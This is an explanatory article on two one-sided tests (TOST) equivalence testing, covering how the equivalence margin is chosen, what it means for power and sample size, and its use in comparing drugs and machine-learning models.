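# Choosing the equivalence margin when testing whether two systems perform the same

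## What a TOST equivalence test claims

An equivalence test is a statistical test of whether two things differ by less than an amount chosen beforehand. This amount, called the equivalence margin (ε), is the smallest difference at which two systems no longer count as practically the same. Drug companies use equivalence tests to show that a generic tablet puts as much of a drug into the blood as the original. Machine-learning researchers use them to check that a retrained, compressed or cheaper model performs as well as the one it would replace, or that a model can stand in for human annotators. The standard method is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST.

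An ordinary significance test cannot show that two systems are equivalent, though people often use it for that. The test assumes there is no difference at all, and its p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one under that assumption.

Suppose a company wants to replace its current model with a cheaper one. Each model answers its own random sample of 50 questions from the same large pool. The current model gets 40 right (80%) and the cheaper one gets 36 (72%). The difference is not statistically significant, since the p-value is 0.35 and the usual cutoff is 0.05. But the 95% confidence interval runs from the cheaper model being 25 percentage points worse to it being 9 points better. The result is non-significant because 50 questions per model are too few to estimate the gap precisely, so it does not show that the two models perform the same.

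This misreading is very common. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined the discussion sections of 599 psychology articles from 2009, 2015 and 2021. Of the articles that discussed a non-significant finding, they estimate that between 76% and 85% treated it as a sign that the effect did not exist. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, describe the same habit in machine learning, where claims that two training methods are "on par" often rest on two or three runs of each. (A run is one complete training with its own random seed.)

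Drug companies used to accept a non-significant result as proof of equivalence if the study also had an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the margin. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that a more precise study can fail this rule when a less precise one passes. With a margin of 20 units and an observed difference of 10, a study with a standard error of 6 (the typical size of the sampling noise) passes, but one with a standard error of 2 fails because it is precise enough to establish that the difference is not zero.

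### Reversing the hypotheses

TOST starts from the opposite assumption. Let Δ be the true difference, meaning the new system's expected score minus the current system's. The hypotheses are:

- Null hypothesis: |Δ| ≥ ε (the systems differ by at least the margin, in one direction or the other)
- Alternative hypothesis: |Δ| < ε (they differ by less than the margin)

Whoever claims equivalence now has to produce evidence against a difference that matters, and a small or noisy study counts against the claim. The null hypothesis has two halves, Δ ≤ −ε and Δ ≥ ε, and the analyst tests each separately. With d for the observed difference and SE for its standard error, the two test statistics are:

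t₋ = (d + ε) / SE

t₊ = (d − ε) / SE

These are ordinary t statistics measured from −ε and +ε instead of from zero. In a large sample, the analyst rejects Δ ≤ −ε at the 5% level if t₋ is above 1.645, and rejects Δ ≥ ε if t₊ is below −1.645. Small samples need a somewhat larger cutoff from the t distribution. Equivalence requires both rejections, so the p-value for the whole procedure is the larger of the two tests' p-values. In *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, Lakens, Scheel and Isager (2018) describe this as asking whether the observed effect would be surprisingly small if the true effect were big enough to matter.

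TOST runs two tests at 5% each but needs no correction for multiple testing, because it declares equivalence only when both tests reject. If the cheaper model is actually worse by ε or more, the analyst can wrongly declare equivalence only by rejecting Δ ≤ −ε, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other test to reject as well can only make the mistake rarer. The same reasoning applies if the model is better by ε or more, and Δ cannot be beyond both margins at once. Knopov and Shvai note that when the two systems' scores vary by different amounts, the usual t test (Welch's) holds its 5% level only approximately, so they checked the actual error rate by simulation.

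Here is a full example. The company decides that a change of less than 5 points in either direction would make no difference to its product, so ε = 5. It then gives each model 2,000 questions. The current model gets 1,600 right (80%) and the cheaper one 1,580 (79%), so d = −1.0 points, with a standard error of 1.277. (The two samples are separate to keep the arithmetic short. If both models answer the same questions, only the standard error changes.)

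t₋ = (−1.0 + 5) / 1.277 = 3.13, with p = 0.0009

t₊ = (−1.0 − 5) / 1.277 = −4.70, with p < 0.0001

Both tests reject, and the company can declare the models equivalent within 5 points, with p = 0.0009.

### The 90% interval

A confidence interval gives the same verdict. Rearranging t₋ > 1.645 gives d − 1.645 × SE > −ε, and rearranging t₊ < −1.645 gives d + 1.645 × SE < ε. Together, these conditions mean that the whole interval d ± 1.645 × SE lies between −ε and +ε. That interval leaves out 5% in each tail, so it is the ordinary 90% confidence interval. In the example it runs from −3.1 to 1.1 points, which is inside ±5.

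*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls the interval rule and the p-value rule "a single decision expressed two ways". Knopov and Shvai recommend reporting the interval next to the margin so that readers can see how close the decision was and the direction of any remaining difference.

For Schuirmann's two hypothetical studies, TOST gives the opposite results to the older rule. With the example's 10 degrees of freedom, the imprecise study's 90% interval runs from about −0.9 to 20.9, so it fails because the interval crosses the margin of 20. The precise study passes, with an interval from about 6.4 to 13.6.

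Using a 90% interval keeps each one-sided test at the 5% level, though readers used to 95% intervals sometimes mistake it for a lowered standard. A 95% interval leaves out only 2.5% in each tail, so requiring it to fit inside the margins amounts to running each test at 2.5%.

### Where the procedure came from

Hodges and Lehmann proposed in 1954 testing whether two means differ by no more than the "smallest difference of practical interest". Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, trace the first test with a fixed margin to Lehmann's 1959 book. The drug industry took up the problem in the 1970s. Westlake, a statistician at Smith, Kline & French, argued that testing for zero difference was irrelevant to approving a new formulation, and in 1976 he proposed a 95% interval centered on zero instead of on the observed difference. Kirkwood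 (1981), in *Bioequivalence Testing*, objected that this hid information. With margins of ±10 and an observed difference of 7.0, the conventional 95% interval of 3.5 to 10.5 fails because it extends beyond the upper margin. Westlake's interval, roughly ±9.8, passes but no longer shows which formulation scored higher. Westlake granted in a published reply that a conventional 90% interval was "really more appropriate", but worried that regulators would see it as a relaxation. With Kirkwood's numbers, that interval would run from about 4.1 to 9.9 and pass. Schuirmann, at the US Food and Drug Administration, put forward TOST in 1981 and published the full comparison with the older method in 1987.

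### Four possible outcomes

An analyst can run TOST alongside the ordinary test for any difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the four combinations of results. In the table, ε is 5 points. TOST uses the 90% interval, and the ordinary test is significant when the 95% interval excludes zero.

| Questions per model | Current model | Cheaper model | 90% interval | 95% interval | Outcome |
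| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 80% | 79% | −3.1 to 1.1 | −3.5 to 1.5 | Equivalent |
| 2,000 | 80% | 76% | −6.2 to −1.8 | −6.6 to −1.4 | Different |
| 20,000 | 80% | 79% | −1.7 to −0.3 | −1.8 to −0.2 | Equivalent and different |
| 50 | 80% | 72% | −22.0 to 6.0 | −24.7 to 8.7 | Undecided |

In the third row, the cheaper model is slightly worse, but by an amount the company had already decided to ignore, so the two test results are consistent. The observed gap is one point, as in the first row, but with ten times as many questions the analyst can distinguish it from zero. Someone who looked only at the significance test would think the third result was worse news than the first, although it is stronger evidence that the loss is small.

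In the second row the cheaper model is worse, but the 90% interval includes −5, so the loss may or may not reach the margin. Failing TOST therefore does not prove that two systems differ by ε or more. Proving that requires a test in the other direction, which Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* calls a minimum effect test. If the cheaper model had scored 72% on 2,000 questions, the 90% interval would have run from −10.2 to −5.8, entirely beyond the margin, and the company could have concluded that the loss was too big.

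The fourth row is the original 50-question comparison. Neither test rejects its null hypothesis, so the only fair conclusion is that the data are inconclusive. Schuirmann states that failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show it to be true, and that another study of the same products could still establish equivalence.

TOST can fail to show equivalence even when the observed difference is well inside the margin. Knopov and Shvai discuss an experiment that compared two ways of training a joint energy-based model, a classifier that also learns how likely its inputs are. The score was AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks one class of items above another (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The two methods scored within 0.006 of each other and the margin was 0.01, but TOST gave p = 0.33 because there were only two runs per method. In their simulation, an experiment of that size had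 about a 3% chance of showing equivalence, so its failure to do so is almost no evidence that the methods differ.

### When one direction is enough

If the company only cares whether the cheaper model answers fewer questions correctly, it can drop the upper test and keep the lower one, whose null hypothesis is Δ ≤ −ε. This is a non-inferiority test, and it succeeds at the 5% level when the lower end of the 90% interval is above −ε. In the worked example, t₋ = 3.13 would have been enough. The choice of test matters more if the cheaper model is clearly better. At 88% on 2,000 questions, it would fail TOST with a 5-point margin but easily pass the non-inferiority test.

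Both directions matter when a deviation either way does harm. A model that stands in for human annotators will distort a dataset if it consistently rates essays higher or lower than people do. A generic tablet is unacceptable if it delivers too much or too little of the drug. A researcher who wants to claim that a change in training had no meaningful effect also needs both tests, since a large improvement or a large loss would refute the claim.

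### What the 5% covers

The 5% is the highest long-run rate at which TOST falsely declares equivalence. Lakens notes that the error rate is 5% when the true difference equals the margin and lower when the difference is larger. Schuirmann's calculations show that the rate also falls well below 5% in very imprecise studies, which rarely find equivalence at all. The 5% is not the probability that a particular pair of systems that passed the test differs by more than ε. The 5% limit is guaranteed only if the analyst did not choose ε by looking at the results.

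"False" in that guarantee means only that the true difference is ε or more. Koobs and Koning stress that the guarantee certifies equivalence only relative to the stated margin. In the 50-question comparison, the 90% interval runs from −22.0 to 6.0, so the two models pass with a margin of 25 points (p = 0.02). The test is valid and its error rate is still at most 5%, but a company that relied on the result could install a model that gets 20 more questions in every hundred wrong. Shrinking the margin can cause the reverse problem. The 2,000-question comparison passes easily at 5 points but fails at 3 (p = 0.06) on the same answers.

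The margin has to come from outside the test. Schuirmann says it should be set by experts in medicine and biopharmaceutics, "not by the statistician!" They are looking for the smallest difference of interest, meaning the smallest one that would change a decision or matter to someone affected. Psychologists call it the smallest effect size of interest, and medical researchers call it a minimum important difference. Tomek and colleagues give a laboratory example in which a drug halves the force a muscle produces, and a researcher wants to know whether acidification could be the cause. Earlier work suggests that pH would have to fall by about 0.3 units to halve the force, so Tomek and colleagues propose margins of ±0.1. If the measured change is reliably within those margins, acidification is not a sufficient explanation.

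They add that there is no universal rule and that researchers may reasonably disagree, but that a stated and justified margin gives critics something definite to argue with. In practice, ε can still differ from the smallest difference of interest, because the analyst can enter any number for ε, while the smallest difference of interest depends on what the systems are for. If ε is larger than that difference, a system can pass while being worse in a way its users would notice. Setting ε too small makes the analyst collect more data than the decision requires.

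## How the margin sets the amount of data needed

Halving the margin quadruples the data an equivalence test needs. The 90% interval has to fit between −ε and +ε, and making an interval half as wide takes four times as many observations. An analyst who knows the margin and roughly how noisy the scores are can work out, before running the comparison, whether it has a realistic chance of showing equivalence.

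### The power formula

Power is the probability that TOST declares equivalence, given a stated true difference. Knopov and Shvai derive an approximate formula for it from the interval rule, treating the standard error as known. For the 90% interval to lie inside the margins, the observed difference d has to land in this range:

−ε + 1.645 × SE < d < ε − 1.645 × SE

Sampling noise uses up 1.645 standard errors of the margin at each end, and only what remains is available for the observed difference. In a large sample, d follows a normal distribution centered on the true difference Δ, with a standard deviation of SE. The probability that it lands in the range is

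power = Φ((ε − Δ)/SE − 1.645) + Φ((ε + Δ)/SE − 1.645) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

When ε is 1.645 standard errors or less, the range is empty and the power is zero. Even an observed difference of exactly zero cannot pass. In the comparison with 50 questions per model, if both models are right 80% of the time, the standard error is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 8 points, so ε would have to be more than 1.645 × 8, or 13.2 points. The company could not have shown equivalence within 5 or 10 points even if each model had got exactly 40 questions right. Lakens also warns that with small samples the interval can be wider than the margins whatever the study finds.

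With 2,000 questions per model, the standard error falls to about 1.26 points. If the two models are equally accurate, the company has a 98% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points but only a 53% chance of showing it within 3, so a failure at 3 points would not be surprising.

### How many items each margin takes

The usual planning target is 80% power when the true difference is zero. With Δ = 0 the formula becomes 2Φ(ε/SE − 1.645) − 1. For this to equal 0.8, Φ has to be 0.9, which means ε/SE − 1.645 = 1.282. The margin therefore has to be about 2.93 standard errors wide. (The 1.282 leaves a 10% chance of missing at each end of the range, which adds up to the 20% chance of failure.)

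If V is the variance that each item contributes to the difference, the squared standard error is V/n. Solving for the number of items gives

n = 8.564 × V / ε²

with ε as a proportion, so that 5 points is 0.05. The value of V depends on the design. If each system answers its own random sample and both are right with probability p, then V = 2p(1 − p), which is 0.32 at 80% accuracy. If both systems answer the same items, each item scores +1 when only the new system is right, −1 when only the current one is, and 0 otherwise. The square of that score is 1 on exactly the items where one system is right and the other wrong. At zero true difference, V is therefore equal to the disagreement rate q.

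| Margin | Separate test sets, both systems 80% accurate (items per system) | Same items for both systems, q = 0.10 (items) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 275 | 86 |
| 5 points | 1,097 | 343 |
| 2 points | 6,852 | 2,141 |
| 1 point | 27,405 | 8,564 |

Shrinking the margin from 10 points to 1 multiplies the number of items needed by a hundred. Giving both systems the same items cuts that number by more than two thirds here, because items that both get right or both get wrong add no noise to the difference. The figure of 86 is rough, because the two systems would disagree on about nine of those items, too few to trust the normal approximation.

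Before using the paired column, an analyst has to estimate q from a pilot or an earlier comparison of similar systems. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) includes planning tables based on past comparisons of compressed models with their originals. For MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions with a typical q of 0.14, the tables list 962 items for a margin of 3 points, 2,164 for 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point. GPQA, a harder set of science questions, has a typical q of 0.048, so it needs about a third as many.

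Singh's item counts are too low to give the stated 80% power when the true difference is zero. The formula behind them uses a z-value of 0.842 where TOST requires 1.282, so the power is only about 60%. Reaching 80% power on MMLU with a 2-point margin takes about 3,000 items, not 2,164. Singh's counts would be correct for a non-inferiority test, which has only one bound.

A non-inferiority test needs less data for this reason. With separate samples and a 5-point margin, it needs 792 items per system instead of 1,097. A stricter error rate requires more data. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires the whole 95% interval to lie inside the margins, which lowers the false-equivalence rate to 2.5%. Replacing 1.645 with 1.96 in the calculation raises the equivalence test's requirement by about 23%,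 from 1,097 to 1,345 items per system.

These counts all assume that the items are independent. Test sets often violate this assumption because they include several questions about one document or several scans from one patient. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, show by simulation that methods that ignore such clusters underestimate the variability of the scores. If a test set has ten questions per document, and the score differences on questions about the same document have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average difference is 1.9 times what the independent-items formula gives. The company then needs 1.9 times as many questions.

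### When the true difference is not zero

Assuming a true difference of zero gives the smallest required sample size, but that assumption is often unrealistic. A company that compresses a model, for instance, usually expects to lose a little accuracy.

If the true difference is half the margin, the observed difference tends to fall nearer one end of the permitted range, and almost all the risk of failure is at that end. The power is then close to Φ(0.5 × ε/SE − 1.645), so reaching 80% requires a margin of 4.97 standard errors instead of 2.93. The number of items needed is proportional to the square of this multiple, so it rises by a factor of 2.9. With a 5-point margin and a true loss of 2.5 points, the company needs about 3,170 questions per model instead of 1,097, ignoring a small change in V. If the true loss is three quarters of the margin, the factor is between 11 and 12.

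Showing equivalence takes less data when the true difference is smaller. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives the example of a study with margins of half a standard deviation and a target power of 90%, which needs 88 people per group if the true difference is zero and 109 if it is a fifth of the margin. The chapter advises against assuming zero when there is good reason to expect a small difference, because the planned sample will be too small and the study will be more likely to end inconclusively. If the true difference equals or exceeds the margin, more data won't help, because TOST is designed to declare such systems equivalent at most 5% of the time.

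### Why more items cannot replace more runs

The counts so far apply to two particular trained models. A claim that a cheaper training method works as well as the standard one also covers models that nobody has trained yet. Training again with a new random seed produces a model with a somewhat different true accuracy, so a single run may produce an unusually accurate model by chance. Testing that model on more questions measures its accuracy more precisely but gives no information about how the next run would turn out.

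Knopov and Shvai separate these two sources of noise with a two-level model. The score of a run is the method's average score, plus a deviation that comes from the seed, plus an error that comes from testing on a limited number of items. If σ² is the variance between seeds, v is the variance from the items, and each method has n runs on its own fresh test samples, then

SE² = 2(σ² + v) / n

A larger test set shrinks v but leaves σ² as it was. For 80% power at zero true difference, the number of runs per method is

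n = 17.13 × (σ² + v) / ε²

Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the test set is so large that v is negligible. With one run per method, the standard error is 1.41 points, so the test cannot show equivalence within any margin below 2.3 points, even with more questions. A margin of 2 points requires 5 runs per method and a margin of 1 point requires 18, or slightly more once the analyst allows for estimating σ from the runs.

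Ignoring variation between seeds also makes the results look far more certain than they are. Knopov and Shvai simulated comparisons in which the true difference was zero and computed 95% intervals by resampling only the test items, a common practice when each method has a single run. When the variation between seeds was large, those intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time. Adding runs did not help, because the method still treated the runs as fixed and just produced narrower intervals.

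Researchers usually score every run on the same benchmark. The observed spread between runs then already includes all the noise relevant to a comparison on that benchmark, so adding v would overstate the number of runs needed. Knopov and Shvai calculate that on SST-2, a benchmark of film-review sentences, adding v would raise the number from 5 to 20 per method. The result applies only to the benchmark used, and the methods could compare differently on other material, however many runs there are.

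The spread between seeds varies widely by task. BERT-family language models have a standard deviation of 6.1 points between runs on RTE, a small benchmark about whether one sentence follows from another. Showing equivalence within 1 point would take 636 runs per method, and even a margin of 5 points would take 27 runs.

### The case with two runs per method

The joint energy-based model experiment is a real example, with two runs per method and a margin of 0.01 AUROC. The observed difference was 0.0056 with a standard error of 0.0080. The 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043, which is almost four times as wide as the equivalence range of −0.01 to 0.01.

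With so few runs, the cutoff of 1.645 is too low. The matching value from the t distribution is 2.92, and 2.92 × 0.0080 is 0.023, more than twice the margin. The approximate formula therefore gives a power of zero. The real power is slightly higher, because two runs sometimes agree closely by luck and make the standard error look much smaller than it is. The 3% power that Knopov and Shvai found by simulation assumes that the two methods are equally good and that the variance equals their estimate. The size of the test set had little to do with this low power, because each run had already classified tens of thousands of images and the estimated variance from the images was only 14% of the variance between runs.

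For 80% power at zero true difference, they calculate that the study needed 12 runs per method. (The normal formula above gives 11, and using the t distribution adds one.) The requirement changes steeply with the margin:

| Margin (AUROC) | Runs per method for 80% power at zero true difference |
| --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 45 |
| 0.0075 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 12 |
| 0.015 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 4, which they round up to 5 |

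The true difference may not be zero, though. If it is 0.0056, the difference observed in the experiment, a study with 12 runs per method has only a 36% chance of showing equivalence. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 42 runs per method.

Knopov and Shvai tested the formula by simulating 270 combinations of run count, seed variation, accuracy and true difference, with 2,000 studies for each. When each method had at least five runs and the predicted power was at least 20%, the prediction was always within 2.5 percentage points of the simulated rate. The prediction was unreliable with two or three runs, so they use five runs whenever the formula gives a smaller number. The false-equivalence rate stayed close to 5% throughout.

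That 5% limit can fail if a small fraction of training runs collapses completely, because five runs will often include none of the failures. The methods can then look equivalent even though one fails more often and its average is worse by more than the margin. A short pilot without failures cannot rule them out. Knopov and Shvai advise checking the individual runs for such failures and treating their frequency as a separate question.

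### Estimating the noise from a pilot

The 12-run figure is weak because it depends on a variance estimated from only two runs per method. Knopov and Shvai's approximate 95% interval for that variance corresponds to a requirement of anywhere from 4 runs to thousands. They call the 12 an order-of-magnitude statement and recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method before the main experiment. Even with five pilot runs per method, the number of runs needed could be anywhere from about half to 3.7 times the estimate.

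They then tested this procedure on 1,000 copies of a small image classifier, each trained from a different seed on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled photographs. Because all the copies come from the same training method, any two groups drawn from them have a true difference of zero. They drew a pilot of five runs for each group, used the pilot's variance in the formula to calculate how many runs were needed, drew that many fresh runs, and applied TOST. They repeated this 5,000 times at each of two margins, with a target power of 80%. The table compares the results with those of an analyst who already knows the variance, and with those of a more cautious rule that uses the upper 80% confidence bound on the pilot's variance instead of the estimate.

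| How the analyst sets the number of runs | Margin of 1 point: median runs per method | Margin of 1 point: declared equivalent | Margin of 1.73 points: median runs per method | Margin of 1.73 points: declared equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the known variance | 33 | 80% | 12 | 79% |
| From the pilot's estimate | 24 | 60% | 9 | 66% |
| From the pilot's upper bound | 39 | 78% | 14 | 80% |

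About two thirds of the pilots led to an experiment that was too small, partly because a variance estimated from a few runs is more often below the true value than above it. A minority of seeds in this set of models also train badly and add much of the spread, and a pilot of ten runs includes none of the worst 5% of seeds about 60% of the time.

The cautious rule nearly restores the intended power but needs many more runs. At a margin of 1 point, it uses 121 runs on average across both methods, including the pilot, compared with 77 with the plain estimate and 66 with the known variance. These results come from one collection of very small networks at two margins, so the exact percentages will not carry over to other models. The tendency to plan too few runs probably will, since it also appeared when Knopov and Shvai repeated the exercise with normally distributed scores.

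### What a small test set can certify

An analyst with a fixed number of items can instead calculate the smallest margin that gives 80% power, which is 2.93 × SE. For two systems that are both 80% accurate on separate test sets, that margin is 16.6 percentage points with 100 items each, 10 points with 275, 5.2 points with 1,000 and 1.7 points with 10,000. Many test sets have a few hundred items, so ten points is often about the smallest margin they allow.

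*MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as math tutors, compared six conditions with 530 dialogues in each. Of the 15 pairs of conditions, 3 passed the equivalence test at a margin of 5 points, and all 15 passed at 10. For one pair, the 90% interval ran from −3.6 to 4.7 points, which implies a standard error of about 2.5. At that standard error, two conditions with identical success rates have roughly a 26% chance of passing at 5 points and a 98% chance at 10. The higher chance of passing makes the wider margin attractive, but it isn't evidence that tutors or pupils could ignore a nine-point gap.

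*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, an audit of the confidence that language models attach to their answers, had a similar shortage of data and kept its margin. Part of the audit compared three pairs of measurement conditions on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, using the Brier score, which measures how far stated probabilities are from actual outcomes. The auditors had registered a margin of 0.015 in advance, and all three comparisons were inconclusive. With 198 questions, a margin that small gives 80% power only if the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences is below about 0.07, and the test has no power if it is above about 0.13. Doubling the margin might have produced three findings of equivalence, but the auditors would have had to justify accepting a difference of 0.03.

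Lakens defends basing the margin on the amount of data available, but only when researchers have no better basis for choosing it. Most theories in psychology do not specify which effects are too small to matter, and there may be no practical consequences to go by either. He proposes that researchers then take the largest sample they are willing to collect and use the smallest effect they could test with adequate power as the margin. With 100 people per group and 80% power, this is ±0.41 standard deviations. He argues that someone who will not recruit more than 100 people per group has, in effect, shown that smaller differences are not worth studying. He also hopes that the practice will get researchers used to stating margins, so that they start to discuss what the margins should be.

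He cautions that a margin of this kind does not show that an effect is too small to matter to anyone, and that researchers who care about smaller effects can run a larger study. If the sample is tiny, the margin will be enormous, which makes it obvious how little the study can exclude. The later textbook chapter discusses a related margin, based on the sample sizes typical in a field, and says that it concerns resources rather than theory. If a study rejects effects above that size, other researchers can conclude that they will need bigger samples.

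The main objection to such a margin is that it reflects the budget, not how much the difference matters. Suppose a new model is truly 5 points worse than the current one, at 75% against 80%. A team with 100 questions per model would set its margin at 16.6 points and have about a 60% chance of declaring the two equivalent, while a team with 10,000 would set its margin at 1.7 points and have almost no chance. The team with less data is much more likely to approve the replacement, although TOST was supposed to stop weak evidence from being rewarded in this way.

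Knopov and Shvai reject the fallback and use the smallest difference of interest. Hong and colleagues likewise ask for a "substantively meaningful threshold" informed by knowledge of the field. In drug regulation, EMA's 2005 guideline on the non-inferiority margin requires both clinical and statistical justification, so a sample-size calculation alone would not be enough.

The test remains valid with the fallback as long as the team fixes its margin before seeing the results. The team can then legitimately report that the models differ by less than 16.6 points. But if it shortens this to "the models are equivalent", readers may wrongly assume that the margin reflects what users would notice. Lakens wrote for researchers who had no other basis for choosing a margin. A company replacing a model rarely has that problem, since it can usually find out what a wrong answer costs and how many more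 wrong answers its users would tolerate.

A budget calculation is still useful for checking whether a planned comparison can support the margin the decision calls for. Suppose a company can afford 275 questions and would not accept a 5-point loss. If each model gets its own 275 questions, the power at a 5-point margin is zero. Giving both models the same 275 questions raises the power to about 67% if q is 0.10. If that is still too low, Singh lists three options: test more items, widen the margin and say so, or report the difference with its interval without claiming equivalence. Widening the margin makes sense only if the company would accept the larger loss.

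## Ten percent of what: points, ratios, averages and successive versions

When a score is itself a percentage, a margin of "ten percent" can mean several things. Suppose the current model is right 95% of the time. If the company accepts a loss of ten percentage points, accuracy can fall to 85% and errors can triple, from 5% to 15%. If it accepts a loss of ten percent of the accuracy, errors can reach 14.5%. If it accepts a ten percent increase in errors, errors can reach only 5.5%.

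The gap is even wider for rare failures. Suppose the current model gives a harmful response to 1% of test prompts. A ten-point margin allows the replacement a harmful rate of up to 11%, while a margin of ten percent of the current rate allows only 1.1%. The table also shows how much data each margin requires, using the formula for separate test sets and 80% power when the true difference is zero.

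| Ten percent means | Errors (now 5%) can reach | Items per model | Harmful responses (now 1%) can reach | Prompts per model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten percentage points | 15% | 82 | 11% | 17 |
| Ten percent of the correct or harmless responses | 14.5% | 91 | 10.9% | 18 |
| Ten percent of the errors or harmful responses | 5.5% | about 32,500 | 1.1% | about 170,000 |

A sample of 17 prompts per model is too small to use, because it would usually draw no harmful response from either model and the normal approximation fails. But it does show how few prompts a ten-point margin requires when the event is rare. The strictest margin may require more prompts than the company can run. A half-point margin requires about 6,800 prompts per model and allows the harmful rate to rise from 1% to 1.5%, which is a 50% increase in harmful responses. A report on a rare event should therefore state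 the margin both in percentage points and as a percentage of the baseline rate.

The same relative rule also allows a proportionally larger rise in errors on benchmarks where accuracy is higher. Losing ten percent of a 50% accuracy raises the error rate by a tenth, from 50% to 55%, while losing ten percent of a 95% accuracy nearly triples it, from 5% to 14.5%.

A percentage of a score makes sense only if zero on the scale means none of the thing measured. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, used a language model to rate other models' responses from 1 to 7. One unmodified model averaged 6.33, so ten percent of its score would be 0.63 points. Relabeling the scale 0 to 6 would lower the average to 5.33 and the margin to 0.53 without changing the responses. Kaplan avoided this problem by using a fixed margin of 0.3 rating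 points.

### Ratio margins

Response time, cost and error rate have a true zero, so an analyst can set a margin on the ratio of the new system's value to the current one's. If the allowed range is 0.90 to 1.10, the verdict can depend on which system is the denominator. For example, if one model's answers average 442 words and another's average 400, the ratio is 1.105 with 400 as the denominator, which is outside the range, and 0.905 with 442 as the denominator, which is inside it.

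A range of 0.90 to 1.11 avoids this, because 1/0.90 is 1.11. On the log scale the limits are −0.105 and +0.105, so the analyst can run ordinary TOST on the difference in logs with ε = 0.105. The 80 to 125 percent rule for generic drugs has the same form, since 1/0.80 is 1.25.

For two proportions a and b, each measured on its own n items, the standard error of the log ratio is approximately

SE = √[(1 − a)/(n × a) + (1 − b)/(n × b)]

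In the earlier comparison with 2,000 questions per model, the current model got 80% right and the cheaper one 79%. The ratio of their accuracies is 0.988, with a 90% interval from 0.96 to 1.01, which is well inside 0.90 to 1.11. The ratio of their error rates is 1.05, with a 90% interval from 0.95 to 1.16, which extends past 1.11. We can conclude that the models' accuracies are within ten percent of each other, but we can't tell whether their error rates are.

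Comparing the average logs of measurements such as response times amounts to comparing their geometric means, which give less weight to a few very slow responses than ordinary averages do. A company that pays for total computing time should test the ratio of the ordinary averages instead.

### Different margins above and below

The upper and lower margins do not have to match. Suppose a company pays for model output by the word. Answers more than 5% longer would exceed its budget, but answers could be 20% shorter before they left out anything users need. A sensible range for the length ratio would be 0.80 to 1.05. The procedure is the same, except that each one-sided test uses its own margin, and the false-equivalence rate is still at most 5%. The narrower margin largely determines how much data the test needs.

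Knopov and Shvai used a margin of ±0.01 AUROC to compare their two training methods. They reasoned that a gain of less than 0.01 would not justify the new method's extra complexity, and that a loss of more than 0.01 would rule it out as a drop-in replacement. Both reasons are plausible, but they could just as well have led to a different number for each side.

### Margins calculated from the data under test

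Psychologists often state margins in standard deviations, because a point on a questionnaire may have no obvious meaning. A common shortcut is to multiply the standard deviation of the study's own data by, say, 0.5, and run TOST as if the result were a fixed number. Campbell (2022), in *Equivalence testing for standardized effect sizes in linear regression*, shows that this makes the test invalid, because the hypothesis then changes with the sample when it should be about the population.

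The valid version tests whether the standardized difference, meaning the true difference divided by the true standard deviation, lies between −0.5 and 0.5. It uses a noncentral t distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating both the difference and the standard deviation.

Campbell compared the two versions on two million simulated datasets for each combination of sample size and margin. With 3,500 people in total and a margin of one standard deviation, the shortcut found equivalence 5.9% of the time instead of 5% when the true difference equaled the margin. With 54 people and a margin of half a standard deviation, it was too conservative, finding equivalence between identical groups 12.9% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the valid test.

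Collecting more data does not remove the excess false positives. The shortcut's standard error includes the noise in the difference but omits the noise in the margin, and both kinds of noise shrink at the same rate as the sample grows. For two equal groups and a margin of one standard deviation, the correct standard error is about 6% larger than the shortcut's, so the false-equivalence rate is about 6% in large samples.

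In practice, the flaw rarely changes the conclusion. Campbell used a margin of 0.48 standard deviations to reanalyze an example from Lakens, a study of 184 people that tested whether exposure to organic food affects moral judgments. The p-value was 0.0014 with the shortcut and 0.0012 with the valid test.

Margins set at ten percent of a measured baseline have the same problem. Suppose an analyst sets ε to a tenth of the current model's measured error rate. If that measurement is too high by chance, the new model benefits from both a wider margin and an easier comparison. With true error rates of 5% and 5.5% and two large test sets of equal size, the new model passes the test against excess errors about 5.8% of the time. With accuracy, the two effects partly cancel, because an overestimated baseline widens the margin but makes the new model look worse. If the true accuracies are 80% and 72%,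 the new model passes the corresponding test about 4.3% of the time.

Treating the baseline as exact causes a much larger error. If the analyst copies the current model's error rate from a published table and counts only the new model's sampling noise, the 5.8% rises to about 13%, assuming the published rate came from an equally large test set. One remedy is to test whether the new error rate minus 1.1 times the current one is below zero, including the noise from both rates in the standard error. The log-ratio test also accounts for the noise in both rates. Another option is to use earlier data to fix ε in points before the comparison begins.

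### Answers that change while the average does not

All of these margins limit the change in an average, and an average can stay the same while many individual answers change. If two models each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly, the new one can fail on as many as 20 questions that the old one got right, while correctly answering the 20 that the old one got wrong. One model would then be right and the other wrong on 40 of the 100 questions.

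Singh compares two versions of the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, compressed to 4 bits per weight with GPTQ and AWQ respectively. On 1,000 grade-school math problems, averaged over five repetitions with different calibration data, the GPTQ version scored 74.3% and the AWQ version 73.7%, a gap of 0.58 points. But on 9.1% of the problems only the GPTQ version was right, and on 8.5% only the AWQ version was. Which version scored higher varied between repetitions.

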